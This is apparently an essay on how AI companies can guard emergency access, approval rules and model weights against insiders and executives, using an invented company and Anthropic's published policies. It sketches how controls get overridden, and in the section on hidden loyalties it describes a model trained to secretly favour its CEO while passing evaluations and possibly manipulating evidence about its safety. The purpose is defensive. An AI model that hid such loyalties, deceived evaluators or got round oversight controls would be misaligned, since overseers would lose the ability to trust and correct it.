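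Joel then has to prove who he is, since an attacker with his password would also make the request in the middle of the night. For some very risky operations, Google requires the same user to confirm the request on a separate, better-protected phone. This protects against someone who has taken over Joel's computer, but not against misuse by Joel himself. Barrett and colleagues also advise letting engineers bypass the company's network controls only from "panic rooms" with extra physical protection. A small company could keep a hardware key in the office safe instead, but Joel would then have to drive to the office while the assistant was down. The chosen method must still work when the company's ordinary login service has failed, so the team should test it regularly.

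The system now looks for a second approver. If the company calls only Tom, and he answers within ten minutes on 70% of nights, Joel will be alone on the other 30%. If it calls three people at once, and each answers 70% of the time independently of the others, none will answer on fewer than 3% of nights (0.3³ = 0.027). Calling several people is worthwhile because a hurried repair can cause another outage. Google analysed its outages from 2015 to 2018 and found that a meaningful fraction, though not most, were caused by one person acting without an engineering or procedural check.

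Tom answers half asleep, having been told that the matter is urgent, and he might approve almost anything. He also needs to be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues mention engineers who don't feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk, and suggest letting them refer an approval to a security team afterwards. The message should show Tom the changed line and name the program the change will replace, because he can judge that in a few minutes but couldn't judge a request for "access to production".

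Narrow emergency access is also easier to audit. If Joel had an interactive session with full control of a server, the log would show that he opened it but not what he did. Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to interpret. So Joel gets only one command, which starts the program with a given hash in the filter service.

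Joel's permission should expire automatically. arc42's *Least Privilege*, a page of sample quality requirements, gives the examples of automatic expiry within 4 hours and a completed review within 2 business days. One hour would be enough for Joel. But the unreviewed program will keep running after his permission expires, so the company needs a separate deadline for reviewing it, such as Monday at noon. If that deadline passes without a review, the system should call a manager rather than remove the program automatically, which would bring back the fault.

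An alert must go out when an operator uses emergency access, not when they close the ticket. Google notifies both its central security team and the team that owns the service. The owners can tell whether there is a real emergency, and the security team is less likely to include the operator's friends. A company should also phone the operator, who can say if someone else is using their account.

Google's cloud customers can use a similar override. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the software logs every use, even if the deployment would have satisfied the policy anyway. Logging every use is sensible because an attacker might test the override on something harmless first. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* lists a break-glass deployment as a possible threat for customers to investigate. The invented company should likewise treat every use as a possible attack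 until someone confirms the emergency.

The system should write the log before it lets Joel act. Under Brucker and Petritsch's model, an emergency policy can carry obligations, such as detailed logging, and the system must refuse access if it can't fulfil all of them. Applied strictly, this rule could lock Joel out when the logging service caused the outage. The company can avoid that by having a second, simpler place to write the record. Letting people in without a record would be worse, because an attacker could then disable the logging service and use emergency access without being logged.

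A log can also make tampering visible. Each entry can include a hash computed from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters entry 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 13. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the system should immediately send the newest hash to a machine that the on-call engineers can't reach. (Administrators who can edit both copies are a harder problem.)

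By 3:05 the assistant is answering normally. Somebody now has to restore the controls, which is easy to forget at that hour. In a large incident, Google appoints a remediation lead who draws up a recovery checklist and assembles a team to carry it out. The invented company's checklist should list every control that Joel bypassed and a test for each one. For example, Joel can try to start a harmless unsigned program and confirm that the servers block it. On Monday, Tom reviews the repair as an ordinary pull request, the signing service signs a normal build, and Ana replaces the emergency program with it. If anyone suspects an intruder, they should talk to the security team before cleaning up, because Joyner and colleagues warn that doing so too early can tip off an attacker.

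If Joel had taken a shared password from an envelope, he would still know it on Monday, so the company would have to change it, along with any keys he could have read during an interactive session. Changing keys in a hurry can cause another outage. Joyner and colleagues suggest introducing a new signing key alongside the old one and dropping the old key once the new one has proved stable. If a thief already has the old key, the company can't wait that long. None of this is necessary if Joel used his own account and one narrow command, because he never saw a secret.

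Finally, someone who took no part has to review what happened, which excludes Joel and also Tom, who approved the request. Barrett and colleagues say that an auditor needs both the right context and the right objective, and that the two can conflict. A teammate can notice that Joel keeps opening something he doesn't need, but may be his friend. An outside auditor isn't his friend, but may want the company to hire them again. Google usually leaves break-glass reviews to the teams, and has a central group look for intrusions that spread from one team to another. The invented company could ask Ana to explain the technical details and have someone from security make the judgement.

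### What the record must contain

That reviewer depends on what the system wrote down during the night. For Joel's emergency, the record might look like this:

| What the record must show | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person, account and device | Joel, his own account, his work laptop, confirmed on his phone |
| Any AI agent involved, with its session, model and instructions | None |
| Reason and reference | Filter blocking almost all questions; ticket opened at 2:14 |
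| Control bypassed | Review and signature, for one program in the filter service |
| Who approved, and who did not answer | Tom at 2:31; two colleagues did not answer |
| Exact action, with the state before and after | Program with hash A replaced by program with hash B; copy of B's code attached |
| How to reverse it | Command that restarts A |
| Start, expiry and end of access | 2:33, 3:33, 3:05 |
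| Alerts and replies | Security team replied at 2:36; filter team replied at 2:50 |
| Proof that the controls are back | Servers refused an unsigned test program at 3:10 |
| Credentials replaced | None needed; Joel saw no shared secret |
| Reviewer, date and finding | Security reviewer, Monday; justified; add a test for this fault |

The copy of the code matters because Joel's repair may exist nowhere else. Google's log entries link to a snapshot of the code the engineer deployed. Recording the command that reverses the action follows Povey's rule. Software should fill in as many of these entries as possible, because a tired engineer writing the record from memory may get the times wrong, and a dishonest one may falsify it.

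### Restricting and loosening

It seems reasonable to require less authority for stopping or restricting an AI system than for loosening its controls. Stopping the system by mistake leaves users without it for a while, whereas switching off a safety filter by mistake may lead to dangerous answers that nobody can take back.

In Brucker and Petritsch's notation, a change restricts access if the new policy refines the old one, and loosens it if the old policy refines the new one. In an emergency, their main model only adds rights. They also sketch a variant that removes rights, in which a person may do something only if the normal policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it.

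For the invented company, the rule might work out as follows:

| Emergency action | Direction | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt AI agents | Restricts | Any on-call engineer alone, or the monitoring system |
| Roll back a model | Depends on what the old version allows | One engineer, if the old version meets a security minimum |
| Disable a faulty safety filter | Loosens | Two people, for a short time |
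| Reach the weights during an outage | Loosens, and nobody can undo a copy | Two people, through a tool that can move or restart the files but not export them |

Halting agents is the simplest case. The control should pause them without deleting their work, so the company can examine what they did and resume them if it was a false alarm. Resuming them loosens the restriction, so it should require a second person.

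However, an attacker can misuse even an emergency power that only restricts access. Joyner and colleagues consider an attacker who has partly taken over a company's systems and uses the emergency mechanism for cancelling stolen credentials to cancel everyone's. To limit the damage, each server can refuse any cancellation list that includes its own credentials. All servers would then ignore a list that cancelled everything, and at least half of them would still work after any single update. The invented company can let one person halt the assistant, but it should not let that person alone cancel the credentials of everyone who could restart it.

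### A rollback that restores an old vulnerability

Suppose release 41 has a known weakness: a certain phrase makes the assistant ignore its safety training. Release 42 fixes this but is then found to give wrong doses for a common medicine. Going back to 41 would stop the wrong doses but bring back the weakness. Each release allows something harmful that the other prevents, so neither refines the other, and the rule about restricting and loosening does not settle the case.

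Joyner and colleagues reject allowing every rollback, because an attacker could bring back a version whose weaknesses are well known. They also reject banning rollbacks entirely, because a company then couldn't return to a version that worked. A company can instead keep a list of forbidden versions, or give every release a security number and have each machine store the lowest number it will accept.

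Release 41 might have security number 7 and release 42 number 8. When 42 comes out, the minimum stays at 7, because a security fix can have faults of its own. Once 42 has proved stable, release 43 raises the minimum to 8, and the machines will never run 41 again. Joel can therefore roll back to 41 on his own until release 43 raises the minimum. Engineers and security staff decide in advance when to rule out the old release, while they have time to think. If someone discovers the wrong doses only after the minimum has gone up, Joel should stop the assistant from taking medical questions and wait for a repaired version.

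To enforce the rule that servers accept only the latest approved bundle and the one before it, the software must count back from the latest approved bundle, whatever is running. If it counts back from the running bundle instead, a malicious operator can go from 43 to 42, then to 41, and so on until they reach a version they know how to exploit. Joyner and colleagues call a similar attack on lists of forbidden versions "unzipping".

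No one should be able to raise the minimum release number alone, even though raising it tightens restrictions. An attacker who set it to the highest possible value would block every later release with a lower number, and recovery would require new keys and delicate special software. The authority needed for a change should therefore depend on how hard it is to undo, as well as whether it tightens or loosens restrictions.

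A rollback may also be slow, as it was with GPT-4o, so a company needs a restriction that it can apply in the meantime.

### A lone operator at night

If Tom and the other two approvers don't answer, Joel can leave the assistant as it is, run his unreviewed repair, or switch off the filter.

When the filter is blocking nearly everything, switching it off may seem like the kindest choice. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 conversations an hour at night, and 1 in 10,000 is a request for seriously dangerous help that only the filter would stop. Switching the filter off would let about two people an hour get that help, while keeping it on would leave almost 20,000 people an hour without an answer, a few of whom might urgently need one.

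Joel should not be able to switch off the filter alone. The company can reduce the harm of an outage beforehand, for instance with a fixed page that gives emergency telephone numbers, but it can't do much about a dangerous answer once someone has it. The estimate of two an hour would also be too low if attackers knew that Joel would switch off the filter whenever it broke, because they would try to break it. Joyner and colleagues warn of the same danger with security checks that let everyone through when a service they depend on is down.

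The repair is harder to decide on. It might be a correct one-line fix, but a program that nobody has reviewed could contain anything. The company could allow it if an automatic test, which Joel can't change, first confirms that the repaired system still blocks a fixed set of dangerous questions. His permission would cover a small share of users and expire after an hour unless somebody approved an extension. This is a compromise, because a malicious Joel could still write a program that passes the test and misbehaves afterwards. If the company finds that risk too high, the assistant will have to stay closed until someone wakes up.

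For a hospital, the same reasoning can lead to the opposite answer. Povey's night staff were also alone, but refusing them access caused harm that nobody could undo. In general, one person should be able to choose the option whose worst mistake is easiest to repair, which for a chat assistant is usually stopping it.

An AI agent would be available at 2:10 and could reasonably have the power to halt things, but there are reasons not to let it act as the operator or the second approver. Optimistic security assumes a large population of benign, cooperating users, and Zurko records much discussion at the workshop about whether it could work with hostile programs. Brucker and Petritsch's system asks users to confirm that they are exceeding their normal authority and will accept responsibility for misuse. That might make Joel hesitate because he could lose his job, but an agent doesn't face that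 risk and may treat the question as one more step in its task. Anthropic's incident agent asked another agent to push a fix, and it would not have needed to ask if it had held break-glass access.

### How many uses to review

If a company can't review every emergency, it can choose some at random. Let s be the share that it reviews and k the number of misuses. Each misuse escapes selection with probability 1 − s, so, if the company selects each use independently, the probability of reviewing at least one misuse is

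1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 10% of uses reviewed and five misuses, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%. That is the chance of catching a misuse only if the reviewer always recognises one. If reviewers recognise a misuse with probability r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ:

| Share reviewed | Misuses | Caught, if reviewers recognise every misuse | Caught, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 5% |
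| 10% | 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10% | 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 76% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 50% |

As with audits of automated approvals, sampling works badly against someone who needs to act only once, such as a person copying a model's weights. As the last row shows, reviewing everything can still miss half of all single misuses if the records are too poor for reviewers to recognise them.

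The invented company should therefore review every use of break-glass access. At three uses a month and two hours per review, this takes 72 hours a year, a small burden compared with losing the weights. If there are too many uses to review, the company should first find out which ordinary tasks are causing them and provide a normal route for those tasks. Until then, it should still review every use that loosened a safety control, touched the weights, logs or credentials, or went ahead without a second approver. It can sample the rest at random, as long as the people using the emergency path can't predict which uses will be reviewed.

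## Administrators and executives who can change the controls

At the invented company, Lena administers the repository, the access system and the signing service, so she can edit the rules that Maya, Tom, Ana and Joel work under. She has no right to approve Maya's release, but she can change who has that right. Accountants use the term "management override" for the ability of those who run a control to suspend or alter it.

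| What Lena can edit | How she could misuse it |
|---|---|
| The approval rule | Set the required approvals to zero, merge a change, restore the rule |
| The access policy | Make herself a reviewer, or create an account for a colleague who doesn't exist |
| The root keys | Name a new signing key and sign any bundle with it |
| The log | Delete the entries that record the other three |

At Bashi AI, a script running with an administrator's rights did the first of these in ten seconds.

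Viktor, the chief executive, may have no permissions on any of these systems, but he can tell Lena to change the rule and dismiss her if she refuses. Least privilege limits what Lena can do but does little to limit Viktor, whose power comes from his authority over people.

### Who checks the administrator?

The company could appoint Omar to approve Lena's changes, but whoever administers the system that enforces that approval could override both of them. Adding another supervisor would leave the same problem, because someone would also have to administer the controls that enforce the supervisor's decisions.

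One answer is to require two people to change the two-party rule itself. Suppose the company has five administrators, and any two can change an ordinary permission. If any two can also change the list of administrators, two conspirators can remove the other three and keep control for good. If changes to the list or the rules need four of the five, the conspirators have to recruit two more people. If each administrator is unavailable 5% of the time, at least four will be available about 98% of the time, which is enough for rules that change a few times a year. The company can also delay each rule change by three days and notify all five administrators, which gives the fifth time to object, but all five work for Viktor.

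A separate group can hold the logs. This doesn't stop an administrator or executive from overriding the controls, but it makes an override hard to hide, provided the group can report it to someone other than the person responsible. If the group answers to that person, they may be the first to hear that it has found the override.

Publication also lets outsiders notice a change. A company that doesn't want attackers to read its access policy can publish the policy's hash every day. Outsiders can then see that the policy changed on Tuesday, but not how, and an auditor can later ask for Tuesday's version and check that it matches the hash. As with Grok's prompts, this works only if software publishes the hash automatically from the system in use.

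An outsider can also hold one of the keys. The company could require that person's signature for changes to the approval rule but not for ordinary releases. Viktor would then need the agreement of someone he can't dismiss before he could change the rule, but the outsider couldn't delay Friday's release.

Finally, the company can make a control impossible to override remotely. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the network lets data leave at one megabyte per second. Copying them out would take almost 12 days, and somebody would probably notice. If Lena can raise the limit to one gigabyte per second, she can copy them in about 17 minutes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, calls for a physical limit on bandwidth, which Lena couldn't change from her keyboard.

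These measures increase the number of people who would have to take part in an override, and the last two add people or obstacles outside Viktor's authority. Everyone involved would still need checking, but this seems to be the most a company can achieve.

### What Anthropic has promised about its staff

In its 2023 call for two-party control, Anthropic said that major technology companies already used the practice to defend against insiders and advanced attackers. It also suggested that governments could require the AI companies they buy from to use it.

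In October 2024 the company published more specific plans, which it called non-binding. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), it intended to apply two-party control to the model weights, with a hardware device as an extra check, and to have the security team review infrastructure changes.

By May 2025, Anthropic had built a system of this kind as one of more than 100 new controls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a second party must authorise each request for the weights when an employee makes it, and that the permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account less likely to expose the weights.

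The report's description of repository controls is more relevant to management override. For repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic required extra reviews of some changes, signatures on every commit and a named team to own critical files. An administrator who wants to weaken a control in that code should therefore need a colleague's review, at least if the requirement covers that change. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. It didn't say how many bypasses there were or who could use them.

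On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard's promise about insiders. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers anyone entitled to request access through the two-party system. The system restrains these people, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough to stop them.

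The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, for example to make biological weapons. It thought these people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't cover an insider who secretly changes the model. The insider doesn't need to steal a copy, because the company will deliver the altered model to its users.

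### "Up to and including the company's CEO"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, says that developers of extremely capable AI should make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access could not use the AI to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls or monitoring to keep employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules for internal use. The policy also mentions that someone might modify a model without authorisation.

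This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. The recommendation would also apply only once AI could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress, although a chief executive could do plenty of damage with a less capable model.

For that stage, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to look for training data or processes that conflict with the published document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic (2026) calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

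The policy distributes authority among the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body:

| Decision | Who proposes or decides | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Approve a risk report and the deployment plans that follow | The chief executive and the officer | Usually nobody; the board and Trust hear afterwards |
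| Approve a report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals' risks | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the Trust |
| Choose external reviewers | The company, after consulting the board | The Trust |

Changing the policy therefore takes more people than approving a deployment under it, which is sensible. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy doesn't require this for reports about the chief executive, who is harder to challenge.

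A board can still rewrite a promise by following the proper procedure. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has required delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead, although the company says it may also pause in others. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so nobody evaded a control, but outsiders who had relied on the earlier promise had no vote on the change.

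The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept release decisions inside each company. Google's check on programs limits what one engineer can do alone, but it protects user data and was not written to protect a model from the executives who own it.

### The dispute over who counts as an insider

ASL-3 promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. On the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Habryka argued on the discussion site LessWrong that the company was probably breaking this promise. His argument had four steps:

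1. Claude's weights run in many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and now Microsoft.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
4. Anthropic therefore wasn't protected against some of the espionage teams it had included in its promise.

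He didn't think the hosting arrangement was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. He complained because he thought the policy's wording should match practice.

Clinton replied for Anthropic that ASL-3 protections applied without exception in every environment, including the cloud. He later pointed out that ASL-3 excluded sophisticated insiders. A second Anthropic employee also said the scenario was out of scope, and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

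This defence works only if "insider" includes people at other companies. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The second employee disputed the figure and said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights, and he admitted he wasn't sure why it used that wording.

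Habryka's reading of the text is better, but it doesn't establish that anyone could steal the weights. Another commenter replied that Amazon builds its cloud so that no operator, however privileged, can reach customers' data, and that a security firm had found no gaps in this claim. Habryka answered that physical attacks are different. Thiergart and colleagues partly support him, saying that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. It remains unknown how hard an attack on Anthropic's actual machines would be.

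Another commenter raised the more troubling point that criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If ASL-3 doesn't protect against employees with access to the weights, it may not protect against criminals using their accounts, even though the standard is meant to cover organised cybercrime.

The dispute shows that if the invented company rents its servers, an administrator at the hosting company may be able to override Lena. The invented company should include such administrators when it decides who counts as an insider.

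Anthropic has since moved away from specific lists of controls, which it found too rigid, and now asks for strong arguments that risks are low. This gives the company room to adapt, but someone like Habryka will find it harder to show that a breach occurred.

### What the SL5 standard would require

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of security levels for model weights in 2024. Anthropic's industry recommendations refer to level 4 for protection against well-resourced attackers. Level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND called it "currently not possible", as Anthropic notes. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

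Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's preliminary draft. They imagine an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an opponent could afford to recruit or blackmail an employee, so the draft is much stricter about insiders than ASL-3:

- Two people must authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearances.
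- Only custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- The company must vet custodians again every 13 months, monitor them intensively and restrict what they do after leaving.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively on machines with direct access to the weights. Those machines run only code that has passed tests and carries a signature.

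The last rule limits what one person can do after a colleague has approved their access.

According to the draft, a company can vet people by interviewing referees and checking lawful sources, but it lacks a government's powers, so it may need government help. The draft also counts a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

It also only partly solves the administrator problem. As with the NIST control it builds on, each company decides which commands need two people. If the company doesn't include editing that list among them, Lena can remove any command from it on her own. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager also certifies that the secure areas meet the standard. At the invented company, both would report to Viktor.

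Security chiefs and engineers from several AI companies contributed to the draft, including Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer. According to the draft, being thanked as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement, let alone that the contributors' employers have adopted it.

### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the risk that a few leaders of an AI company could override its controls to make its models secretly loyal to those leaders. This would be worse than theft or a rushed launch, which are what people usually think of when they imagine an override.

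Suppose Viktor wants this. He has Lena suspend the review rule for one training run and adds examples that teach the model to favour his interests when it can do so unnoticed. The model behaves normally in evaluations, so the company releases it. Government departments adopt it, and the company's own engineers use it to build the next model, which may inherit its loyalty to him. Viktor then has models working for him in many institutions, and none of them can refuse on grounds of conscience.

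The argument depends heavily on how many people have to know about the plan. If each participant has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 92% with 50 people and 23% with five. As AI takes over more of the work of training AI, a leader needs fewer human accomplices, which weakens one of the oldest protections against abuse of power.

The technical part is the least certain. Souly and colleagues found that planting a narrow backdoor can take surprisingly few documents. But a backdoor triggered by one phrase is far simpler than a loyalty that the model acts on when it recognises an opportunity, that stays hidden from testers and that survives later training. Evidence that such a backdoor can be planted therefore doesn't prove that such a loyalty can be.

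Another objection is that executives have too much to lose. Critics made a similar argument to Habryka about stealing a rival's weights, saying that it would be a felony and that the damage to the company would far exceed the gain. He pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the huge consequences of being caught. The example shows that fear of punishment doesn't always prevent corporate fraud, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this fraud is.

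Protection against theft can also make hidden loyalties easier to create. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives everyone else a version with minimal redactions, because some information is too sensitive to spread further. This reduces the number of people who can leak a secret to a competitor, but also the number who can notice that management is hiding something. A company should therefore choose the people with full access from several departments and let them take concerns directly to the board.

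As with backdoors, the invented company's best defence is probably to control the training run, but here people outside Viktor's chain of command should hold the record of the run's code and data. Using the company's own AI to search that record has a weakness because the model might share the loyalty. Anthropic warns that very capable systems might manipulate the evidence about their safety.

### How much outside checks can do

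Companies have stronger reasons to keep a promise when outsiders can find out if they break it. Anthropic's policy commits it to several checks that make this possible, but they have different limits.

About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The review could reveal that the board never approved a policy change, but it doesn't assess whether the change was wise. Separate external reviewers judge the reasoning in a risk report and publish their comments. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything in the report. But employees write the report, and the reviewers have no stated right to inspect the systems it describes, so they might not find something that Viktor's staff left out.

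That review is required only when the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require the review, though it was running pilots. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time, and someone in Viktor's position can't refuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more intrusive approach, in which auditors would examine a company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. They could see training processes and governance records and interview staff. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. It says the companies with the most advanced AI should soon aim for the second, in which auditors depend less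 on what the company tells them.

Auditors would need the fourth level to rule out significant deception by the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, audits will catch careless executives more reliably than dishonest ones who control the evidence.

Auditors also need independence from the companies that pay them. The proposal would make them disclose financial relationships, prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. It would also create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. That body would itself need oversight, but it would be a useful addition because it would answer to the government rather than to an AI company.

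An audit also goes out of date. Lena could restore the approval rule on the morning the auditors arrive and suspend it when they leave. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and withdrawing a conclusion when its assumptions no longer hold. The invented company could give its auditor a live feed of changes to the approval rule, the root keys and the list of administrators. These changes should be rare, so a person could look at each one.

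A company can end a voluntary check whenever it wants. According to Anthropic, laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws make it harder for a developer to have no policy, but requiring developers to publish a framework is weaker than requiring them to admit an auditor. For management override, the important question is whether an executive who dislikes the auditor's findings can end the audit.

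### What three people can separate

Much of this assumes a company with administrators, a board and a security team. Suppose instead that the company has only three people, Maya, Tom and Ana. In 2023, Anthropic said that even new AI companies without large resources could implement two-party control. These three could follow the basic rule, which takes only two people, but they couldn't give every role to a different person.

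| Duty | What the three can do | What they must compensate for |
|---|---|---|
| Review | One writes a change and another approves it | A choice of only two reviewers, who are probably friends |
| Signing and deployment | Automated services do both | One of the three administers those services |
| Changing the rules | Two people open the administrator account together | No independent administrator |
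| Keeping the log | An outside service stores copies that none of them can delete alone | Nobody has the job of reading it |
| Emergencies | One acts, one approves and the third reviews | One person alone at night may only stop the assistant |

The administrator account deserves the most attention. It should require a password and a physical security key, with Maya keeping the password and Tom keeping the key, so that neither can change the approval rule alone. Nobody should use the account for daily work. They also have to protect account recovery, because if the password-reset message goes to Maya and lets her register a new key, she can get in without Tom. AI agents should never have access to this account.

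A team of three can manage absences. If each person is away on 10% of working days, independently of the others, at least two are present on about 97% of days. On the remaining days, the team waits or uses its emergency procedure, but it shouldn't let an agent stand in as the second person.

The team can get some independent oversight from an adviser, investor or former colleague. This person could receive an automatic message whenever someone changes the approval rule, and phone one of the other two team members to ask why. They wouldn't need to understand the weights to notice that somebody switched off review at midnight. An hour a month would be enough to go through the rest of the log.

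If Maya founded the company and can dismiss the other two, she has the same power as Viktor but no board like his. The outside adviser should therefore not depend on her for income, and the alerts should continue unless both Tom and the adviser agree to stop them.
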